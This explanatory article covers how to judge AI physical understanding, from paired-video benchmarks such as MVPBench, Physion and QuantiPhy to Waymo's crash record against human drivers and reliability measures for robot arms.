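An evaluator can ask a vision-language model questions about a video, but the model may answer correctly without using the video. For example, if a test asks whether a stack of blocks will stay up, and the stack falls in most of the videos, a model that always answers "no" gets a high score.

MVPBench (Minimal Video Pairs) prevents this shortcut. According to Meta's *Leaderboard*, each question comes with two videos that differ only slightly but have opposite answers. For example, a stack of blocks might stay up in one video and fall in the other, where the top block is a little further out. A model scores only if it gets both right. One that ignores the video gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while one that guesses between two options scores 25%. CORE-100 uses paired scenarios for the same purpose.

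The leaderboard tracks MVPBench, IntPhys 2 and a third benchmark called CausalVQA, which asks what is likely to happen next in real-world videos or what would have happened if something had been different. When Meta set it up in June 2025, it entered these scores:

| | IntPhys 2 | MVPBench | CausalVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 92.9% | 84.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, joined to a language model where needed | 56.4% | 44.5% | 39.0% |
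| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | – | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.1% | 29.6% | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision | – | 20.7% | 45.3% |

LLaVA-OneVision, a small open-weight model, scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MVPBench, which would happen if it often gave the same answer for both videos. V-JEPA 2 ranked first among these models on two benchmarks and last on the third, so a single ranking for "physical understanding" would be misleading.

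All these models are at least a year and a half old, and their developers have replaced them several times. The gap on these video tests may have shrunk as fast as the one on SimpleBench did, so the June 2025 scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. The human scores are still a useful target.

Punzo and colleagues also tested V-JEPA with a trained readout on a version of MVPBench, and it got both videos right in 95.0% of pairs. That is higher than the human score of 92.9%, but it doesn't show that the system is better than people, because the researchers kept only the questions they could turn into a choice between plausible and implausible, and they trained the readout on labelled examples of that choice.

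### Predicting what happens next

Recognising an impossible event is easier than predicting a possible one, because the event has already happened. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests prediction. It has 1,200 test clips of simulated objects, 150 for each of eight scenarios such as falling dominoes, rolling balls and draped cloth. A person sees 1.5 seconds of a clip, then predicts whether a red object will end up touching a yellow one.

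In 2021, no model that worked from images came close to people on Physion. Programs that received the exact position of every object from the simulator matched people, so Bear and colleagues thought the main difficulty was extracting the objects from the picture.

By 2026 the gap between AI and people had almost closed. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at 73.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 74.2% for people, using answers from about 100 people for each clip. They then checked whether the model and the people were right about the same clips, and found large differences between scenarios.

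| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | People | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 63.8% | +11.8 |
| Containers | 80.8% | 76.0% | +4.8 |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% | +4.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 80.3% | +3.5 |
| Falling objects | 69.7% | 74.0% | −4.3 |
| Cloth | 60.9% | 67.7% | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% | −11.8 |

The model did better than people when the arrangement of the objects, such as whether a ring is around a post, largely determines the outcome. People did better at dominoes, where one event sets off the next. Li, Zheng and colleagues think this is consistent with the model relying on visible cues and people simulating the scene in their heads, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how either makes its predictions. They also warn that some of the rolling clips depend on how the computer drew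 a ledge, so the gap between people and the model on those clips may have little to do with physics.

V-JEPA 2 can't answer a yes-or-no question by itself, so the team froze it and trained a readout on about 8,000 labelled clips from the same eight scenarios. They repeated this training eight times with different random starting points. People had ten practice clips. The 73.2% therefore reflects the model and readout together. A larger or fully retrained model might make different mistakes.

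### How far the model differs from people

To compare the answers clip by clip, Li, Zheng and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two judges who each say "yes" to half the clips at random will agree on half of them. The model agreed with the majority of people on 73.6% of clips, so kappa is roughly (0.736 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.47 (the exact figure was 0.48). When the team split the people into two random halves, the majority answers of the two halves matched on 95.2% of clips, for a kappa of 0.91.

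The 0.91 compares two crowds of about 50, so it does not show that two individuals nearly always agree, or that the model disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. Crowds agree far more than individuals do. If 70% of people say "yes" to a clip, two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time, while two crowds of 50 will almost always both have a majority for "yes".

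A fairer comparison is how often the model and a single person each agree with the majority of people. On any clip, at least as many people side with the majority as answer correctly. Since people are right 74.2% of the time on average, a typical person must agree with the majority at least 74.2% of the time. The true figure is probably closer to 80%, because the majority is wrong on some clips. The model's 73.6% is not much lower.

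The model stands out because its differences from people are consistent. Its eight versions shared most of their mistakes, with a kappa of 0.80 between one half of them and the other, so a vote among them would change few answers.

The average person is wrong on about a quarter of the Physion clips, which is less than one nine of reliability. Bear and colleagues found that about a tenth of the clips fooled at least two people in three, often because something was hidden or about to topple either way. People still rarely drop things or knock them over in a kitchen, because there they don't have to decide after 1.5 seconds whether a tower of bowls will fall. They can look again, steady it with a hand or take the top bowl off, none of which Physion allows.

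The clips people find hardest can also make a model look better than it is. On clips that fewer than half of the people got right, people averaged 30.7% and V-JEPA 2 averaged 50.4%, about the same as random guessing. This comparison includes only clips on which most people failed, so any system that fails on different clips will seem to beat them.

### Estimating speeds and sizes

Catching a ball or pulling out into traffic requires a rough idea of how fast something is moving. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can estimate speed numerically. Each of its 3,355 questions comes with a video and one known quantity. In one example, the model is told that billiard balls are 57.4 mm across and has to give the speed of the orange ball.

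The known quantity gives the scale for converting pixels to real distances. If a ball 57.4 mm wide spans 20 pixels, each pixel represents 2.87 mm. If the ball moves 60 pixels in a fifth of a second, it has travelled about 172 mm, so its speed is about 86 cm per second.

Answers earn partial credit based on ten limits on the error, from 50% down to 5%. The score is the share of limits that an answer meets, so an answer that is 22% off meets six and earns 0.6.

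By this measure, people averaged 55.6 out of 100 and GPT-5.1, the newest and best model listed, averaged 53.1. The model scored slightly higher than people, 58.3 against 57.9, on one of the four kinds of question, which involves movement towards or away from the camera and gives a speed or acceleration as the known quantity.

Li, Xiang and colleagues then tested whether the models were measuring quantities or guessing them. On the questions used for this test, GPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the video and 39.0 without it, so it could get more than two-thirds of its score by guessing typical speeds and sizes. The older GPT-5 did better without the video than with it. When the team changed the known quantity to an unrealistic value, GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4, and its answers often stayed close to realistic values.

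That last result is weaker evidence against the systems than it appears. One altered question gave a car's length as 5,670 metres, and a person might well assume a typing error and answer for a normal car. The published human score covers only the ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how people would answer the altered ones. The test without the video is stronger evidence, because the video matters on any sensible reading of the question.

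The newest models in QuantiPhy are from November 2025. A newer benchmark, *TriPhysBench* (2026), also tests models on physical problems, some of which require measurement. The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a mean score of 0.50 out of 1, and five of the six did worse on the problems that required measurement. The two benchmarks score answers differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether newer models have improved, but the *TriPhysBench* results suggest that reading quantities off a picture is still hard for them.

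### Judging generated video

Because a video generator's predictions are visible, researchers can test its physical understanding more directly by filming a real event, giving the generator the opening, and comparing its continuation with the rest of the footage. Some researchers argue that a model can't continue a video well without learning the physics behind it. Others think it could learn to make things look right without learning the physics. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) describes Physics-IQ, a benchmark made to help settle this disagreement.

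The team filmed 66 events, such as a ball hitting a row of dominoes and liquid running over an object. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much movement appears. Real events never repeat exactly, so the team filmed each one twice. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

In the first results, from early 2025, the best generator scored about 30. OpenAI's Sora produced some of the most convincing videos but scored only about 10, so a video could look realistic and still get the physics wrong. By June 2026, the best score had reached 62, according to Wizwand's *Physics-IQ*, a page that collects published results. If the set-ups are comparable, the best score roughly doubled in about a year and a half.

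The method has no human score because people can't produce video of what they imagine. It can also penalise a reasonable prediction. If a pencil balanced on its point could fall either way, a generator that shows it falling left loses marks when the real pencil fell right. Both takes of the real event share the same set-up, but the opening frames may not show every detail of it.

### Choosing a test and using the result

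The right test depends on what the system will have to do. A robot that stacks crates has to predict whether a stack will hold, so Physion is more relevant to it than IntPhys 2. A self-driving car needs to estimate speeds and distances, so QuantiPhy is more relevant, though a car can also use radar or laser sensors, which none of the vision-language models in these tests had. IntPhys 2 can help show whether a system keeps track of things it can no longer see, such as a child who has walked behind a parked van. A high score on one of these tests is little evidence of how a system would do on the others. The system also doesn't touch anything or face the consequences of a wrong prediction in any of them.

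A system that matches people's accuracy but makes different mistakes can be more useful as a second opinion than one that makes the same mistakes, provided there is time to check when the system and the person disagree. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 75% of clips and disagree on 26.4%, as the model and the crowd did on Physion. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so each is wrong alone on 13.2% of clips and both are wrong on 11.8%. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time. Two equally accurate judges who disagreed on only 4.8% of clips, like the two halves of the crowd, would be right 76% of the time when they agreed.

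The same difference is a danger when the model works alone, because people will expect it to fail where they would. A warehouse manager might assign someone to watch the machine when it handles linked parts, which people find difficult, but leave it alone with a row of upright boxes that could knock each other over. Physion's figures suggest that the machine needs more supervision with the boxes. The manager needs its results broken down by type of task, because an overall score would not show this.

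## Judging a deployed system: driverless taxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis allow a fuller comparison with people than any of these tests. They do a complete job on public roads, police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities, and Waymo publishes mileage and crash data that anyone can download and check.

### Building the human benchmark

An evaluator first has to decide what counts as a failure. Waymo uses several levels of severity, including crashes that cause any injury, those in which an airbag deploys, and those that seriously injure or kill someone. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. It gets the data on its own crashes from reports that operators of driverless cars must file under a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order.

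The human crashes come from state police records for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street their cars use, which excludes freeways. They then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of them, but it looks twice as bad when compared with one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

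The next step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice per million in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average across the city is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, the fair human rate to compare them with is 4.8. Waymo does this kind of reweighting across many small areas of each city.

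The last step corrects for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so every 68 in their records count as 100. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% lower than that of human drivers, instead of 82% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

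### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Multiplying the human crash rate by this distance gives the number of crashes expected from average drivers. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
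|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

In terms of nines, Waymo is ahead by about 1.3 for serious crashes and three-quarters of one for injury crashes.

The reduction varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage for any one city therefore depends heavily on how accurately the analysts estimated the human crash rate there.

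The breakdown by type of crash is more informative about what the cars do well.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
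| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Knock-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo does best at avoiding crashes that a driver can prevent by watching the road and obeying signals, and less well when the other driver has more control over the outcome. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag where 13 were expected, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

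Few of Waymo's worst crashes seem to be the software's fault. Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious crashes in a batch of data up to June 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, when a front wheel came off a car in Austin.

### An interval for three crashes

Three is a small number, and luck could have made it one or seven. The Poisson distribution describes how much such counts vary when events are rare and independent. If the true average for this distance is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k crashes is

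e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of λ at which three or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 8.77

The lower end is the value at which three or more would have a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.62

Dividing both by the 58 expected crashes gives 15% and 1%. On these data, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is therefore 85% to 99% below the human benchmark.

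The count could be slightly too low. Waymo asks for the police report only when its own filing describes an injury as serious or fatal, so an injury that the company called moderate and the police called incapacitating would not be counted. Recent cases may also be missing, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until the report arrives. Waymo (2026) had reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected by March, a 94% reduction, which implies the same count of three. The next three months therefore added about eight expected crashes but no actual ones, perhaps partly because some police reports were still outstanding. But such errors would not change the conclusion. If six more crashes turned out to be serious, the total of nine would still be 84% below the benchmark, and at least 71% below it at the edge of the interval.

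The data provide much less evidence about deaths. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, average drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, though this is a rough guide because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so at most three of its counted crashes were fatal. The upper end of the interval for fatal crashes would be 3.7 if none was fatal and 5.6 if one was, and both intervals include three. Waymo has driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance would show parity with human drivers at best, and only if nobody had died.

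Waymo agrees that its cars have driven too few miles to support a finding on deaths, and offers a simulation instead. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that the advantage extends to deaths, though Waymo tested its own software, and a reconstruction includes only the hazards that its makers put in.

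### Checks on the company's figures

Waymo employees do most of this analysis, which is a reason for doubt, though their method has been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the first 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%, and no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse. The intersection figure is the same in data covering nearly five times the distance, so it was probably not due to early luck.

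The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, came closer to rebuilding the data than peer reviewers, who usually check only the method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies, filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then dropped those that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

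That left 736 crashes, most of them trivial. The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count. They judged that 22% of the crashes met or might meet this test, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, those 64 crashes amount to a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

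The judgement about calling the police is subjective, and the crash descriptions come from the companies. But average drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so errors in judgement could explain the whole gap only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 136 Waymo crashes. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, which is evidence against the suspicion that they cause such crashes by braking unpredictably.

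The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. IIHS found only a 35% reduction there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference comes from counting different kinds of crash in different years. Reweighting probably explains much of the rest, because IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small. The national conclusion looks secure despite the apparent uncertainty in individual cities' percentages.

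IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage figures. In February 2026, before the IIHS study appeared, David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than "an equivalent one driven by a human", as Fortune (2026) reported. The IIHS result answers much of that objection, but it doesn't establish that the robotaxi and human trips were equivalent.

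### Which drivers, which cars and whose help

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. As a rough estimate using the earlier correction for alcohol, if removing drunk driving cut serious crashes by 30%, as it does deaths, the expected number would fall from 58 to about 41. Waymo's count of three would still be 93% lower, or 78% lower at the least favorable end of the interval.

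Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and safety features. In a 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, this suggests that the drop in injury crashes is not simply due to robotaxis carrying no one between fares.

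Other limits are harder to remove. According to analysts cited by Quartz, the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results apply only to mapped city streets in places with little snow. The human mileage data are yearly averages, so nobody can adjust for the higher crash rates late at night.

The cars also have laser sensors and radar and can monitor every direction at once. A laser measures the distance to a cyclist directly, while a person or a vision-language model has to estimate it from an image. A low crash rate is therefore good evidence that the whole machine is reliable, but weaker evidence that its neural networks understand the scene.

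In uncertain situations, the cars can also send questions to remote staff, who answer without driving the car. Waymo cites an outside audit that found that this arrangement was consistent with good industry practice and that the cars were autonomous. For a passenger choosing how to get home, this help counts in the car's favour. But a crash rate doesn't show what the software can do alone, because it doesn't include how often the cars ask for help or what they would have done without an answer.

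### Stopped school buses

A driver who passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the offence rarely appears in crash statistics. It is still a dangerous failure to understand context, since the bus's flashing lights and stop arm mean children may be crossing.

In the autumn of 2025 the Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. Claims Journal reports that in one case the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that it had updated its software to fix the problem, but five of the violations came after that letter.

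Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November. On 1 December one of its cars passed an Austin school bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports that the school district had repeatedly asked Waymo to suspend operations and said the company refused. On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles for the defect. The cars didn't have to return to a garage, because the recall was for software and they already had the update.

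An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how the failure can happen. The National Transportation Safety Board used video to reconstruct it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading children in Austin. Several human drivers went past. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

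The software had detected the relevant fact and sent the right question to a remote assistant who could see the scene. The assistant made the error. But the car had no urgent reason to move, and a careful driver who suspected that the bus was loading would have waited until the lights went off. The remote assistant was meant to be a safeguard, but in this case made the car less cautious than it had been.

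Five of the six vehicles that passed that bus had human drivers. Such violations are common, and a yearly survey of American school bus drivers puts them in the tens of millions per school year. A fair comparison would need the number of buses that people and Waymo cars each encounter, and nobody has published those figures. So the incidents show that Waymo's cars are unreliable at this task, but not that they are less reliable than the average human driver.

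Incidents continued, including one on 25 March that led to another NTSB inquiry, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA opened the recall query on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. The query covers cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, which make up nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the fix. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

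That finding shows that the fix was incomplete, but not that it had no effect. Waymo's published mileage more than doubled, from the 127 million miles Fortune reported in February to 271.3 million through June, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if each mile had become safer. The query is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

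Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If true, this is encouraging but limited evidence. Schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the violation and somebody follows up. By the rule of three, the strength of a clean record depends on how many loading buses the cars met in that time, and Waymo did not give that number.

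### Slowing down and carrying on

A second recall followed a similar pattern. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car may slow "but not stop" when it detects a lane that might be impassable.

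In both recalls, the cars could detect the hazard, or at least react to it, but sometimes drove on anyway. This behaviour resembles that of the models in the car wash experiments, where the hidden constraint influenced their decision but did not determine it. Nobody outside Waymo has shown that the cause is similar.

Waymo first responded to the flood by restricting where its cars could go. It tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reports that it limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. These restrictions are sensible, and a taxi company can impose them overnight. They make the service safer by giving the cars easier driving conditions, so a better record afterwards would not be evidence that the cars had become better at judging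 floodwater. Human drivers misjudge floodwater too, and many of the people who drown in American floods die in vehicles they drove into it.

A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 is harder to classify. According to the NTSB and Teoh and colleagues, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school braked but hit a nine-year-old, who had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. That speed is not fast, but whether the car should have been going more slowly depends on what a good driver would expect outside a school. A machine's quick reactions can only partly make up for a lack of foresight, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Once the brakes are on, a car doing 10 mph needs about a third of the distance to stop that it would need at 17 mph.

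### Tesla's missing miles

Other companies' records show that the method quickly becomes unreliable without good data. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with cars that rely on cameras, arguing that people drive by sight. Another article in Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with two rates for human drivers. The first, from Tesla's safety reports, is one crash per 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis four times as likely to crash as people. The second, which Fortune attributes to NHTSA, is one per 500,000 miles, which makes them more than eight times as likely.

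The second comparison seems to contain the counting error described earlier. One crash per 500,000 miles is two per million, close to the national figure of 1.9 crashes. If the comparison used the figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles instead, average drivers would have had 2.6 crashes over the distance, and Tesla's rate would be a little over five times theirs.

Even that is probably too harsh, because the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police. In the IIHS study, about 22% of the incidents that companies reported were serious enough to count. If the same were true of Tesla's, about three of the 14 would count, which is roughly what average drivers would have had. The true share was probably higher, since NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold just before Tesla's service began, but this is hard to check because Tesla's reports are heavily redacted, as Carscoops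 notes. The early cars also carried a human monitor, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, and monitors may have prevented crashes that the software would have had alone. On this evidence, Tesla's record could be anywhere from about as good as human drivers' to much worse.

Later reports are more favorable to Tesla but provide weaker evidence. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a filing for mid-June to mid-July that lists two incidents. In both, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. In June, Electrek reported 18 Tesla incidents since launch, compared with about 697 for Waymo. But it also reported that few Tesla robotaxis were running, while Waymo was completing more than 500,000 paid trips a week. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and a crash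 rate can't be calculated without both.

The assessment should also include the companies that gave up. Uber's programme ended after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. IIHS thought 50 of Cruise's crashes were worth reporting to the police, but the researchers did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's record is strong evidence that a driverless service can crash less than people do on these streets, but Waymo is the company that succeeded, so its record is poor evidence of how the next company's cars will perform.

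## Judging robots that handle objects

A robot that loads a dishwasher or fills a box with parts has to touch things, while a driverless car mainly has to avoid them. Much of the difficulty of handling objects lies in that contact. There is also less evidence on how reliable these robots are than there is for cars, because mistakes such as dropping a cup aren't officially recorded the way crashes are.

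### From camera image to movement

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the basket", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, so it learns to output what the person did next. According to *ActionFlow* (2025), many VLAs encode a movement as a string of pieces and generate them one at a time, as a language model generates words, so a longer string takes longer to compute.

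This delay affects how the robot moves. In a test that *vla.cpp* (2026) describes, an industrial arm picked up a cup, carried it to a basket and let go. The network output 25 small movements at once, and the arm carried them out at 20 per second, then waited for the next batch. For 1.25 seconds at a time, the arm was following a plan based on an old picture. If the cup slipped early in a batch, the arm would carry on as if it still held it. The waiting also reduced the average pace:

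movements per second ≈ 25 / (waiting time in seconds + 1.25)

The wait ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds depending on the computing set-up, and the measured pace fell from 17.7 movements per second to 5.0. In 80 runs, every failure happened when the arm released the cup.

Many humanoid robots use two models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. One plans the task, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each step into commands for the body. General-purpose language models can also control robots, usually by writing code or choosing where the hand should go next. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller engineers had already trained.

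### Why contact makes small errors grow

In *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports two tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm. In 20 attempts at each task, the model put a red block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100% for the bowl and from 1% to 32% for the puzzle, but these ranges are still far apart.

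Putting a block in a bowl and fitting a piece into a puzzle both involve finding an object, gripping it and carrying it, but the bowl allows much larger errors. If the bowl is 15 cm across and the block is 3 cm wide, the hand can be several centimetres off in any direction. A puzzle slot may allow an error of only a millimetre. A piece that catches on the edge of the slot tilts, and pushing harder wedges it in place.

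A small slip can become a large one because an object usually meets less friction once it starts to slide. The robot's hand often hides the object at that moment, so a robot that relies on cameras may not detect the slip until the object has fallen.

Training by imitation adds to the problem. People who record demonstrations mostly do the task well, so the network gets few examples of mistakes such as a half-dropped cup. A small error then puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes such compounding errors as a known weakness of robots that learn only by copying.

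Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's own figures for its July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2. A humanoid unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. Installing is probably harder because the robot has to line up threads that the bulb partly hides, while a bulb already in its socket has its threads lined up.

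Robots don't always need new sensors to handle difficult contact with objects. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a household test says he expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. Robots beat his test within months, which shows that they can do such tasks but not how often they would succeed on an ordinary day.

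### What to count

No single number describes a robot's reliability well, so an evaluator needs several.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | How long they took and how bad the failures were |
| Speed | Items completed per hour | How much time people spent helping |
| Interventions per hour | Times a person stepped in, divided by hours of running | Failures that no one noticed |
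| Mean time between failures or assists | Running time divided by the number of failures and assists | Whether each one cost a second or an hour |
| Recovery rate | Slips the robot put right alone, divided by all slips | How often it slipped |
| Success in new places | Success rate in rooms absent from its training | How different those rooms were |

*Habilis-β* (2026) measures the mean time between interventions over a continuous one-hour run. A robot that needs help three times in the hour has a mean of 20 minutes. For a robot that needs no help, the formula would divide by zero, but the rule of three still gives a lower limit. An hour without interventions is consistent with a true rate of up to about three per hour, so it shows only that the mean is probably at least 20 minutes.

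Speed and reliability also affect each other, so a success rate means little unless the evaluator gives the speed too. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) describes an attempt to train a network to predict the chance of failure at each speed, so that the robot could use the fastest one with a tolerable risk. The network performed poorly because it had too few recorded runs to learn from.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) combines speed and reliability in a single curve, which shows the share of items a robot has successfully moved after 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on. If the robot drops an item and picks it up again, the item counts as a slow success. If the item is lost for good, its time counts as infinite, so the curve levels off below 100%. The gap between that level and 100% is the rate of hard failures, which the robot can't recover from.

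Most published tests are too small to compare robots closely. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. By his calculation, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in success rate would take 600 to 1,500 paired runs per condition.

### What 96% means on a production line

A robot that handles one part every 30 seconds and succeeds 96% of the time will fail about 40 times in 1,000 parts, which take a little over eight hours. How serious those failures are depends on what the robot does after each one.

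| Response to a failure | Parts still wrong per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Notices every failure and retries once | 1.6 |
| Notices nine failures in ten and retries once | 5.4 |
| Never notices | 40 |

In the first case, the retries take about 20 minutes of the shift, which a factory might well accept. But if in one failure out of ten the robot drops the part into a machine, stopping the line for 15 minutes each time, the factory loses an hour, even though the success rate is the same.

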